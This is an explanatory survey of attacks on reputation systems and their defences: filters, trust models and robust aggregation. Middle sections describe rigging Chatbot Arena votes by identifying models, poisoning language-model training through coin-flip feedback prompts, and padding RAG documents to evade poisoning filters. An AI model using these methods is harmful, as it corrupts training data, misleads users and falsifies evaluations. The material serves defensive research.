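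The choice of attackers also favours the defence. DGTEN compares the numbers it has learned for two linked users, ignores the link if they are too dissimilar, and otherwise gives it more weight the more similar they are. In the simulation, the false ratings come from accounts as far as possible from the target in the network, which are likely to be dissimilar to it. An adaptive attacker would first make its accounts resemble the target's usual partners. Usman and Lee acknowledge that attackers who manufacture similarity could get past the defence, and that brief attacks within a single period can go undetected because the model merges everything in that period.

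So these attackers need to know who has rated whom, but nothing about the model, and they do not solve the two-level problem. The results also measure accuracy over all predicted ratings, whereas accuracy on the users under attack is what matters to a slandered trader. A model could misjudge many of those users and still keep 98 per cent of its overall performance.

### Leaderboards of language models

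Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. A high rank is valuable publicity for a model's developer.

The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry fit. Each model i has a rating r_i, and the probability that voters prefer model i to model j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))).

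The fitted ratings are those that make the recorded votes most likely. If model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes and neither has been compared with any other model, the estimated gap between their ratings is ln(60/40), or 0.41. Chatbot Arena displays ratings on the scale used in chess, where this gap is 70 points. Twenty false votes for B would reduce the gap to zero. Old votes count as much as new ones in this fit, so an attacker gains nothing by timing the false votes.

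The attacker must first find out which model wrote an answer. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that asking "Who are you?" identified a model's family more than 90 per cent of the time. Chatbot Arena already discarded votes where an answer named its model, so the researchers also trained a detector by sending each model the same prompt 50 times and fitting a simple classifier to the words in the answers. With well-chosen prompts, it identified most target models with over 95 per cent accuracy. The detector cost about $440 to build.

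Huang and colleagues then added false votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted only when the detector reported the target model, and otherwise left without voting:

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts sent | False share of the model's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 3.4% |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.2% |
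| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 | 3.7% |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 | 3.9% |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 13.5% |

Even 3,127 votes are less than 0.2 per cent of all the votes on the site. The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because, with 129 models and two in each contest, a particular model appears only about once in 65 contests.

### Votes on other models

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can raise a target model's rank by rigging contests in which it doesn't appear. This works because the ratings are all fitted together, so a vote between two models can change the rating of a third. Suppose target T has met only model B and won half of 100 votes. Its rival R has met only model C and won 55 of 100. B and C have split their own 100 votes evenly. The fit puts T level with B and C, and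 R 35 points above them. The attacker then adds twelve false votes for B over C. This puts B 37 points above C, and T stays level with B, so T overtakes R although neither appeared in a rigged contest.

On a real leaderboard, each model has been compared with many others and a single indirect vote has much less effect, but an attacker has many more contests to exploit. Min and colleagues train a classifier to recognise every model, then calculate for each contest whether a win, a loss, a tie or no vote would help the target most. One version of the attack needs the full record of past votes, while another needs only the published ratings and approximates each vote's effect with the simpler chess rating formula.

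In simulations with 1.7 million historical votes, 129 models and perfect identification, 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1 per cent of the total, raised the target by about ten places on average. Voting only in the target's own contests raised it by about four. When the target appeared in no new contests, votes in contests between other models still raised it by five or six places. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes reduced the gains by about one place at most.

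The ten-place and four-place figures are averages over several fairly small models, such as Llama-2-13B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. The tests with indirect votes alone, or with other people's votes added, started from 92nd place. None of these gains can be compared directly with a move from second to first, which is the move whose cost Huang and colleagues measured. Min and colleagues claim that a few hundred rigged votes can improve a model's rank, but the ten-place average took 20,000. They also ran a smaller and more realistic simulation, with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a classifier that sometimes misidentified models. There, the two versions of the attack gained about five and three places.

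### What Chatbot Arena did about it

Huang and colleagues reported the problem to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on countermeasures. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often a user could vote and some detection of malicious users. By the time the paper appeared in January 2025, the developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA. They said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard.

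These measures raise the price of an attack. If an attack needs N actions, the site allows m actions per account, and accounts and actions each have a price, then

cost = (N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the detector.

Without defences, the $440 detector is almost the whole cost of the attack. Huang and colleagues also suggest rejecting previously used prompts, which would force the attacker to train a new detector, at about $2.20, for each new prompt. Moving from second to first place would then cost about $99,000 if each of the 45,000 contests needed a new prompt. If the rule let the attacker reuse prompts from contests where it didn't vote, the cost would be only about $1,500.

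Detecting rigged voting is harder than estimating its cost. A statistical test can identify users whose preferences differ from everyone else's, but an attacker can pass it by following the public ranking in contests that don't involve the target. Min and colleagues mixed about 20 per cent normal votes into one version of their attack, which lowered the detection rate to 20 per cent and reduced the gain in rank by less than 15 per cent. Huang and colleagues propose publishing a slightly altered ranking and looking for voters who follow its errors, although larger alterations make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

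### Language models tuned on users' votes

Companies that run language models also collect votes on individual answers and use them in later training. A user who wants to poison this process has less control than a fake reviewer, because the model writes the answer and the user can only vote on it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed how a user can get around this limit.

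The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails. The attacker then approves the response if it is false and disapproves of it if it is true. In one test, the false statement described an invented African animal called a wag. Adding the ordinary question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the prompt helps the model associate the false statement with that question.

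The coin matters because training works best on answers that are neither certain nor very rare. If the false answer appears with probability p, the attacker can approve it in only that fraction of attempts. Each approval shifts the model by an amount roughly proportional to 1 − p, since training can change little once an answer is almost certain. The average shift per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and about 25 times smaller when p is 1 per cent. Hillel and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43 per cent of trials. Zephyr, the small open model they used for most of their tests, included it in 68 per cent.

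They then trained the model on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of them poisoned. The main training method, KTO, makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. Before training, the model chose the false statement about the wag in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent if the attacker had added the ordinary question. The rate for false financial news, such as a 9 per cent fall in the American stock market, rose from 34 to 81 per cent. The model's results on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a company that checked only such a test would not have noticed the poisoning.

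Multiple-choice questions overstate the danger, because they show the model the false answer. When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions about what a wag was, or about the market, the model went back to its original answers, even with 40 per cent of 5,000 examples poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16 per cent of the time. Insecure programming habits were much easier to implant. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model switched off a standard check of a website's identity in 60 per cent of open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can more easily make a model favour something it can already do than teach it a new fact.

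The share of poisoned data may matter less than the number of poisoned examples. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced false choices 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned examples all push in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and does not counteract them. If so, a large volume of honest feedback would protect a language model less than it protects an average rating. But 10,000 examples is a small collection, and the test does not show that 100 poisoned examples would be enough in a much larger one.

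The training method also made a large difference. Under DPO, another common method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the figures were about 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open ones. These are far lower than the figures under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

The attacker in these tests needs only a user account and does not have to know the model's weights or other people's feedback. But the feedback data were simulated, and the trained models were small, with about seven billion parameters. Hillel and colleagues did not test a commercial service, where undisclosed safeguards might remove repeated coin-flip prompts before training. They told the major providers about the attack.

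## Filtering out suspicious feedback before learning

A platform can inspect each new report before its model learns from it and discard any that look false. The reports that pass make up the filter's feasible set. An attacker who knows the filter's rule will try to do as much damage as possible with reports in that set, while the filter may discard honest reports of unusual experiences.

### Dropping raters who disagree with the score

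Jøsang and Ismail's beta score counts every report, so Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter to it in 2004. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (Zhang, 2012) describes how the filter works. If a customer has reported p good sales and n bad ones by a seller, those reports define a beta distribution with parameters p + 1 and n + 1. It shows how likely each possible success rate is, judging by that customer's reports alone. The filter calculates the seller's score from everybody's reports, then discards the reports of any customer whose distribution has that score in its lowest or highest few per cent. It recalculates the score and repeats the check until there are no more reports to discard.

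Suppose the cut-offs are 1 and 99 per cent. Seven honest customers have each reported four good sales by a seller, and three slanderers have each reported four bad ones. The overall score is 29/42, or 0.69. In a slanderer's distribution, 99 per cent of the probability lies below 0.60, so the filter drops all three. In an honest customer's distribution, 99 per cent lies above 0.40, so all seven stay. The score rises to 29/30, or 0.97.

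The result depends on which group is in the majority. If five honest customers and five slanderers each submit nine reports, the score is 0.50. The honest customers' distributions start at 0.63 and the slanderers' end at 0.37, so the score lies outside all of them and the filter drops all ten people. If seven of the ten are slanderers, the filter drops the three honest customers and the score falls to 0.02.

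In *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen saw the same collapse in a simulated market with 90 buyers and six sellers. When half the buyers were dishonest, the filter did about as well as chance at telling who was lying. Over 120 days, it came to label almost every honest buyer dishonest.

### Checking raters against personal experience

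A buyer who has already dealt with some sellers can use those dealings to judge other people's advice, whatever the majority says. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) builds a model on this idea. The buyer first calculates a beta score from personal dealings with the seller alone, then the probability that the seller's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of that score. With no dealings, the score is 0.5 and the probability for a margin of 0.1 is 0.2. If the probability is below a set minimum, the buyer asks others for advice.

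TRAVOS then compares each adviser's earlier, similar advice with what happened to the buyer afterwards. If an adviser gave eight sellers scores near 0.9 and six of them went on to cheat the buyer, the adviser's next score of 0.9 will count for little. This works badly if sellers change, because praise that was accurate when the adviser gave it can look dishonest later. When the sellers in the simulated market behaved honestly at first and then started cheating, TRAVOS became little better than chance at identifying dishonest advisers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to TRAVOS's assumption that sellers behave consistently.

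Another method, iCLUB, groups similar ratings into clusters. If the buyer has enough experience with a seller, iCLUB keeps only the advisers whose ratings of that seller fall in the same cluster as the buyer's own. Otherwise, it looks for advisers who agree with the buyer about all the other sellers and uses them to judge everyone else's ratings. If there are none, it follows the majority.

Zhang and Cohen's "personalised" model combines both kinds of evidence. It gives an adviser the trust value

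w × private reputation + (1 − w) × public reputation.

An adviser's private reputation measures how well their ratings agree with the buyer's, and their public reputation measures how well those ratings agree with everyone else's. The weight w on private reputation grows with the number of sellers that both the buyer and the adviser have rated, so only new buyers rely on the majority.

### Four models against six attacks

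Zhang tested these four models in a simulated market with ten honest and ten dishonest sellers. One seller of each type was much larger than the rest, and these two together received half of all purchases. Twenty buyers each bought once a day for 100 days. Some of the buyers lied to promote the large dishonest seller over its honest rival, six of them in the basic attacks and 14 in the Sybil attacks.

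The result is the number of purchases honest buyers made from the honest large seller minus the number they made from the dishonest one, divided by the number they were expected to make from the two together. A result of 1 means honest buyers always chose the honest seller, and −1 means they always chose the dishonest one. Chance variation in the number of purchases can push a result slightly past these limits. The table gives averages over 50 runs. In its last four rows, the market used two models in sequence.

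| Model | Constant lying | Camouflage | Whitewashing | Sybil | Sybil + camouflage | Sybil + whitewashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta filter | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.48 | −0.98 | −0.63 | −0.60 |
| iCLUB | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.16 |
| TRAVOS | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Personalised | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| TRAVOS, then beta filter | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.91 | −0.57 | 0.98 |
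| TRAVOS, then iCLUB | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Personalised, then beta filter | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Personalised, then iCLUB | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

No model withstood all six attacks, but every model withstood camouflage, in which attackers rate honestly at first and lie later, as long as the attackers were a minority.

The beta filter failed against whitewashing even though only six of the 20 buyers were lying. Each liar left one false rating a day and opened a new account the next day. With cut-offs of 1 and 99 per cent, the filter keeps an account that has filed one bad report if the overall score is between 0.005 and 0.90. It keeps an honest buyer who has filed 50 good reports only if the score is at least 0.91. As honest buyers gained experience, the filter became more likely to drop them and keep the new accounts.

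TRAVOS and the personalised model reduce a rater's influence instead of removing the rater. Both use the formula

score = (Σ τp + 1) / (Σ τp + Σ τn + 2),

where τ is a rater's trust value and p and n are the rater's good and bad reports. Suppose six honest raters with τ = 0.6 each report one good sale by an honest seller, and 14 liars with τ = 0.4 each report a bad one. The model correctly trusts the liars less, but the seller still scores only 4.6/11.2, or 0.41. With trust values of 0.9 and 0.1, the score would be 0.73. Liars who open new accounts every day never build up enough of a record for their trust to fall that far.

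The successful combinations solve this by removing everyone whose trust value is below 0.5, then filtering the remaining ratings. In the example, this would leave only the six honest raters. Filtering first worked less well. With the beta filter first, the market remained vulnerable to the same four attacks as before, because the filter had already removed honest raters. With iCLUB first, the results were always positive but fell to about 0.7 against whitewashing Sybil accounts.

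Three of the combinations withstood every attack, but Zhang notes that the Sybil attackers' trust was often only slightly below 0.5. TRAVOS followed by the beta filter failed against camouflaged Sybil accounts because trust in most of them ended up slightly above 0.5. Zhang's attackers followed fixed patterns and did not aim for the 0.5 threshold. An adaptive attacker could add honest ratings until trust in each account rose above it.

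Honest buyers also had a lot of experience to judge advisers by, because each made about 100 purchases from only 20 sellers. In a market with thousands of sellers, a buyer and an adviser may have no sellers in common, and the personalised model would then have to follow the majority.

### Filters for a trained model

Filters for a trained model look at the features of each record. As before, let x be the features of a sale and y its outcome, +1 for good and −1 for bad. Wang and colleagues studied three filters for models that learn by online gradient descent:

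- The norm filter accepts a record if ‖x‖ ≤ R, where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature list treated as an arrow from zero.
- The distance-to-centroid filter accepts it if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ, where μ_y is the average of known records with the same outcome.
- The slab filter accepts it if |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages for good and bad outcomes.

The last two filters also apply the norm limit. The slab filter measures a record's distance from its class average only along the line between the two class averages. Suppose good sales average (2, 1) on two features and bad sales average (−2, 1). A good sale at (2, 4) is 3 units from the average good sale, so a strict distance filter would reject it. Its slab score is zero because it is unusual only on the second feature, which doesn't separate good sales from bad ones here.

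### A simple attack from inside the feasible set

Each update in online gradient descent adds a positive multiple of y·x to the model's coefficients θ. An attacker who wants the coefficients to reach a target θ* can therefore submit a record whose feature vector points in the direction from θ to θ*, with the outcome +1. This moves the model straight towards the target. If the record falls outside the feasible set, the attacker scales its features up or down until it fits, or reverses the signs of both its features and its outcome, which has the same effect on the model.

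Near the target the attacker uses shorter records, but each one still covers at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is a tenth, the distance after k records is 0.9^k of the original. The attacker needs 44 records to cover 99 per cent of the distance and 88 to cover 99.99 per cent. In general, Wang and colleagues prove that the attack gets within ε of the target once the number of records exceeds

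C log(λ/ε),

where λ is the length of θ* and C depends on the filter and the learning rate.

This always works against the norm filter. Its feasible set is a ball centred on zero, which contains short records pointing in every direction, so the attacker can always submit at least a shortened version of the arrow. A smaller R only forces the attacker to take smaller steps. When R is small, C grows roughly in proportion to 1/(ηR), so halving R roughly doubles C, but it also makes the filter reject more honest records.

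The other two filters have the same weakness if their thresholds are loose enough to accept records near zero. In the two-feature example, this happens when τ exceeds 2.24 for the distance filter or 8 for the slab filter.

A tighter threshold can make some attacks impossible, however many records the attacker sends. The total change in the coefficients is a sum of positive multiples of acceptable values of y·x. Dividing that sum by the total of the multipliers gives a weighted average of those values, which stays inside any convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains them all. So if no point in such a region has the same direction as the change from the initial coefficients to the target, no sequence of records can take the model to the target.

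With a slab threshold below 8, the filter in the example accepts a good sale only if its first feature is positive, and a bad sale only if its first feature is negative. Every accepted record then raises the first coefficient, so an attacker cannot reverse it.

This protection doesn't cover every goal an attacker might have. A false good sale at (0.1, 4) has a slab score of 7.6 and gets through if R allows it. It raises the second coefficient 40 times as much as the first, so an attacker could still make the model rely on a feature unrelated to honesty.

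### What happened on four data sets

Wang and colleagues tested the filters on four tasks with two possible answers: classifying breast tumours (nine features), film reviews (100 features) and two sets of small images (784 features each). In one experiment, the attacker added between 80 and 200 records after the honest data and tried to reverse the model completely. The norm filter was the weakest. The slab filter often prevented the attack even when it accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the honest records.

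A second experiment was more like a marketplace. False records made up 10 per cent of a stream of 400 or 1,000 records and appeared at random positions. The attacker wanted the model to make as many mistakes as possible over the whole stream. The filters' thresholds let through 30, 50, 70, 90 or 100 per cent of the honest records, and error rates were usually lowest at 70 or 90 per cent. Stricter filters removed too much of the honest data the model needed, and looser ones let the attacker poison the model quickly. The slab filter did best on all four tasks. The distance filter beat the norm filter on the tumours and images but not on the film reviews.

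The difficulty of the task mattered too. The tumour model made the fewest mistakes, because a few honest records quickly repaired the damage. On the film reviews, attacks on weakly defended models caused more than one mistake per false record.

Two artificial examples, both with a norm filter and an attacker who adds one false record for every ten honest ones, show how large this effect can be. In the first, there is a single feature, always +1 or −1, whose sign gives the outcome, and the attacker cannot cause mistakes on more than 10 per cent of the honest records. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each honest record contains information about only one of them. The attacker can almost certainly cause mistakes on at least half of the first million honest records, because one false record can shift many coefficients at once and each honest record corrects only one. A reputation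 model with many rarely used features may therefore be easier to poison than one with a few informative features.

### The need for clean data

The distance and slab filters need the averages μ₊ and μ₋. Wang and colleagues calculated them from a clean reference set, which is data that the defender has verified and the attacker can't change. If the platform instead kept updating the averages with whatever passed the filter, an attacker could shift them, as in Kloft and Laskov's attack, but if it never updated them, the filter would go out of date.

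In *Detecting false testimonies in reputation systems using self-organizing maps*, Bankovic, Vallejo and colleagues used clustering to look for unusual combinations of recommendations in a simulated network of 50 devices. Trained on clean data, the detector found every attacker without a false alarm as long as at most 28.6 per cent of the devices were bad-mouthing others, or at most 20 per cent were ballot stuffing. When the training data already contained attacks, it missed more attackers and wrongly accused more honest devices. In the bad-mouthing test with 28.6 per cent attackers, Bankovic and colleagues say detection remained possible if at least 40 per cent of the training data was clean.

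A marketplace could build a reference set from test purchases or sales it has investigated, but it would need examples of both good and bad outcomes. Public registries of AI agents such as ERC-8004 have little such data.

### Measuring the harm a record does

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a method developed for spam filters, tests how each record affects the model's accuracy. The platform keeps a holdout set of verified records that the model never trains on. It compares the model's accuracy on this set before and after training on a new record, and rejects the record if accuracy falls by more than a set amount. Suppose a model correctly predicts 900 of 1,000 verified sales, but only 880 after learning from one new report. If that drop exceeds the limit, the platform discards the report and restores the old coefficients.

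This would catch the simple attack if each of its records did visible damage on its own. But if the limit is two extra mistakes per record, an attacker can add 50 mistakes by sending 50 records that each cause one. The platform can guard against this by also testing records in batches, although a bad batch will usually contain honest records.

RONI is also poor at detecting attacks on a single seller. Under the beta score, a false report changes only one seller's score, so a holdout set without that seller can't reveal it. To protect every seller, the platform would need verified sales for each one, and it could then calculate much of the score directly from those sales.

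Honest reports can also fail the test. If sellers invent a new kind of fraud, the first honest reports of it may make the model worse at predicting older sales, so the holdout set has to be recent as well as clean.

### Attackers who know the filter

Filters often work well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks that account for the filter, and these attacks got past several common filters. They also studied how few distinct false records an attacker needs. An attacker can repeat a few distinct records many times to form a dense group, which a filter that looks for isolated records may treat as normal.

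They designed their attack for a model that trains on all its data at once. Wang and colleagues adapted it to online learning and found it ineffective because it doesn't account for the order of the data. A filter that stops this attack in an online test may not stop attackers who plan for online updates.

Testing a filter against a weak attack can be misleading. Some language models look up documents in a collection before they answer, and attackers can add false documents to it. Several filters check the retrieved documents before the model reads them. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested such filters in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* and found that many published tests used false documents with obvious giveaways. For example, the code for one widely used attack puts the target question at the start of every false document.

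Kumar and Sahaym deleted only this question. The search system still retrieved 93 per cent of the false documents for their target questions, but a filter called RAGuard now missed 76 per cent of them, up from 19 per cent. In another test they padded false medical documents with shuffled words until they were as long as genuine ones. The share that passed the first stage of a filter called TrustRAG rose from zero to 83 per cent.

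After the padding, Kumar and Sahaym's own trained filter still gave a false document a higher suspicion score than a genuine one about 95 per cent of the time. But the scores had shifted so far that the filter missed 98.6 per cent of the false documents at the threshold it used. Resetting the threshold so that it wrongly blocked 5 per cent of genuine documents reduced the share it missed to 32 per cent. When the attacker knew how the filter worked, it missed 97.7 per cent of the false documents.

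These filters read text, so the figures don't apply to star ratings, but the same problem could affect a rating filter if its test data contain identical scores or accounts created on the same day. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations, 12 of which did not report how many genuine documents the filter blocked at the threshold it would use in practice. That number matters because a filter can catch every attack by blocking every document.

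### Honest reports that filters discard

Most reports on a healthy platform are honest, so even an accurate filter may discard more honest reports than false ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports are false, and a filter rejects 90 per cent of the false ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It removes 90 false reports and 495 honest ones.

Some filters make far more mistakes than this. When Kumar and Sahaym ran published document filters themselves, TrustRAG's first stage blocked 24 per cent of genuine documents, and a filter that looks for contradictions between documents blocked 42 per cent.

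A filter's mistakes also affect some groups more than others. A model that predicts outcomes may still work well without a tenth of its honest records if the rest are similar. But a filter tends to discard the least typical records, which in a reputation system may include the only warnings about a seller.

Suppose a seller has 100 customers who each submit one report, and has cheated nine of them. The ordinary beta score is 92/102, or 0.902. With a cut-off of 99 per cent, Whitby's filter drops any customer whose only report is bad when the score is above 0.90. It discards all nine complaints, and the score rises to 92/93, or 0.99. If the seller cheats one more customer, the score before filtering is 0.89, so the filter keeps all ten complaints. A seller who knows the rule can cheat almost one customer in ten and keep a nearly perfect score without anyone submitting a false report.

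The same filter can reject newcomers who praise a good seller. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a seller with 500 good reports and no bad ones, whose score is 501/502, or 0.998. For a customer with one good report, the 99 per cent cut-off is 0.995, which is below the seller's score, so the filter rejects the customer as less positive than the overall score. It also rejects customers with two or three good reports, but keeps one with five. In their simulated market, where 20 per cent of buyers were dishonest, the filter began to reject honest buyers after 20 to 40 days, and it did so more often when buyers left many ratings.

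Filters based on personal experience can penalise honest minorities in a different way. Teacy and colleagues point out that a seller may put more effort into serving valued customers than others. If a buyer gets good service, honest complaints from neglected customers won't match that buyer's experience, and TRAVOS will reduce those customers' influence as if they had lied.

The personalised model was designed partly to address the problems newcomers face. In the simulated market, it did much better than TRAVOS in the first ten days, when buyers had little experience of their own. It also limits how many ratings it counts from one person in a given period, which keeps prolific raters from dominating. But the public part of its trust value still depends on the majority, and its performance fell when 40 per cent of buyers were dishonest.

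Another remedy is to set the threshold according to the cost of each kind of mistake. If accepting a false report does ρ times as much harm as rejecting an honest one, the platform should reject a report when the probability that it is false exceeds

1 / (1 + ρ).

With ρ = 4, the threshold is 0.2. If losing an honest complaint does four times as much harm as accepting a false one, ρ is 1/4 and the threshold rises to 0.8. Kumar and Sahaym used a rule of this kind for documents, but it changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test conditions, because most scores were already close to 0 or 1. The rule also requires the filter's probabilities to be accurate, and they no longer were once Kumar and Sahaym had padded the false documents.

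As a third option, their design can send a doubtful document for review before deciding. A reputation platform could do this with complaints that contradict a good record, although an attacker could flood the reviewers with doubtful cases. Keeping rejected reports on file would also help, because an online learner that deletes a record cannot learn from it later, even if an investigation shows that the customer told the truth. The beta filter, by contrast, can restore a customer's reports when it next recalculates the score.

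## Trimmed means, medians and other robust aggregation

Robust aggregation accepts every report, where a filter would keep some from reaching the model, and combines them using a rule that gives extreme values little influence. The platform therefore doesn't have to judge individual customers, and most of these rules don't need a clean reference set.

### Three alternatives to the mean

The median's breakdown point is one half. When the number of ratings is even, the median is the average of the two middle ones.

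A trimmed mean discards the highest share β of the ratings and the lowest share β, then averages the rest. Its breakdown point is β, because once false ratings at one end exceed that share, at least one of them stays in the average.

A clipped mean keeps every rating but limits its distance from a reference score v to a radius τ. Ratings above v + τ count as v + τ, ratings below v − τ count as v − τ, and the score is the average of the results. With a fixed reference, the score can't leave the range from v − τ to v + τ, so it never breaks down in the strict sense, but honest ratings can't move it outside that range either. If the reference is the median of the same ratings, the breakdown point is again one half.

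Suppose a seller has twenty honest ratings of 80 and an attacker adds ratings of 100. The table compares the plain mean with the median, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 20 per cent of ratings, and a mean that clips ratings to between 75 and 85. The lower rows repeat the test with twenty honest ratings spread from 61 to 99 in steps of 2, which also average 80.

| Ratings | Plain mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Clipped mean |
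|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty honest 80s | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| … and five false 100s | 84 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| … and six false 100s | 84.6 | 80 | 81.25 | 81.2 |
| Honest ratings from 61 to 99 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| … and five false 100s | 84 | 85 | 85 | 81 |
| … and five false 95s | 83 | 85 | 84.6 | 81 |

Five false ratings are exactly a fifth of 25, so the trimmed mean, which drops a fifth of the ratings from each end, discards them all. A sixth false rating brings the total to 26, but a fifth of 26 rounds down to five, so one false rating stays in the average. On a scale without an upper limit, six false ratings of a million would move the trimmed mean to 62,575.

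When the honest ratings differ, the trimmed mean also discards all five false 100s, but it does worse than the plain mean. It drops the five lowest honest ratings to balance the cut at the top, and the remaining honest ratings average 85. The median rises to 85 for the same reason. The false 95s shift every estimate in the table, although they aren't unusual, since five honest customers gave 91 or more.

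The clipped mean moves least because the reference of 80 was correct. If the software clipped the same ratings again using 81 as the reference, and kept repeating this with each new result, the score would settle at 85, the same as the median.

### One person, many accounts

Trimming limits the influence of a share of the ratings, whoever sent them. If the platform trims a share β of the ratings at each end and n ratings are honest, it can discard up to βn/(1 − β) false ones at one end. In the example, that is five with a 20 per cent trim and thirteen with a 40 per cent trim. Six false ratings are therefore too many for the 20 per cent trim to discard, whether they come from six people or from one person with six accounts.

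With enough accounts, trimming helps the attacker. One operator on Base had funded 80 accounts. If that many accounts all gave 100 to the seller with twenty honest ratings of 80, the trimmed mean would discard the lowest twenty ratings, which are all the honest ones, and give the seller a score of 100. The plain mean would be 96.

A platform can average each account's ratings before trimming, so that rating the same seller a thousand times has no more effect than rating it once. This doesn't stop someone who opens a thousand accounts. Trimming also doesn't help when there are very few ratings. The ERC-8004 registry of AI agents averages without trimming, but even a 20 per cent trim would remove no ratings from an agent that has fewer than five.

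### Combining updates to a trained model

Several marketplaces might use federated learning to train one fraud model without showing each other their customers' records. A server sends the model's current coefficients to every contributor. Each contributor calculates from its own records how the coefficients should change and sends back the changes, called an update. The server combines the updates, changes the model and starts another round. Researchers call a contributor that may send anything "Byzantine".

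Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no average with fixed weights can withstand even one malicious contributor. The attacker can calculate an update that moves the average to any chosen value, just as a single rating of 290 could set an agent's average in the registry. This works for any weight except zero, so if a poor reputation reduces the attacker's weight, the attacker only has to send a larger update.

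Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, take the median or trimmed mean of each coefficient separately. If five marketplaces propose changes of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 9 to the coefficient on account age, the median change is 0.2. Their analysis assumes that m contributors each hold n records from the same source, and that a fraction α of the contributors are dishonest. If the loss has a single clear minimum, the trimmed mean brings the coefficients to within roughly

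α/√n + 1/√(nm)

of the best values, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of coefficients. The median's bound has an extra term, 1/n. Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the two terms of the formula.

The first term is the error caused by dishonest contributors, and the second is ordinary sampling error. With 100 contributors, 10,000 records each and α = 0.1, both terms are 0.001. With 10,000 contributors, a tenth of them still dishonest, the second term would fall to 0.0001 and the first would stay the same.

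For the trimmed mean, the fraction of values trimmed from each end (β) must be at least the fraction of attackers (α) and less than one half, so the server needs to know an upper limit on the number of attackers. Extreme honest values must also be very rare. The median tolerates somewhat more extreme honest values, and the server doesn't need to know α, though α must be somewhat below one half.

Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean on handwritten digits with 40 machines. They reversed the labels on 5 per cent of the machines, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. With plain averaging, this attack lowered a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent. Accuracy was 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 per cent with the trimmed mean.

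Taking the median or trimmed mean of each coefficient separately can be inaccurate in a large model, because small errors in many coefficients add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that the error of both rules can grow with √d, where d is the number of coefficients, if honest updates are assumed only to have a limited spread in every direction. This factor is 100 for a model with 10,000 coefficients, and the best methods avoid it.

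### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues look at each update as a whole. They first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluders can defeat this. One distorts the average and the other matches the distorted average, as in the temperature-sensor attack on iterative filtering.

Krum ignores distant updates. If up to f of the m contributors may be dishonest, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It then uses the update with the lowest total and discards the rest.

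Suppose seven contributors each send one number, and two of them may be dishonest. The honest numbers are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and both false ones are 5. Krum scores each number by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. The three middle honest numbers each score 0.06. Each false number scores about 30, because its only close neighbour is the other false one.

Krum's guarantee requires fairly accurate honest updates and 2f + 2 < m, where m is the number of contributors and f the number who are dishonest. If an honest update typically misses the true gradient by s, Krum's choice is on average within ηs of it, where η depends on m and f. The guarantee holds only if ηs is smaller than the gradient. With 51 contributors, 12 of them dishonest, η is about 23.5, so the gradient must be more than 23 times as large as the typical honest error. As the model approaches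 its best coefficients, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and this condition fails unless contributors base each update on more and more records.

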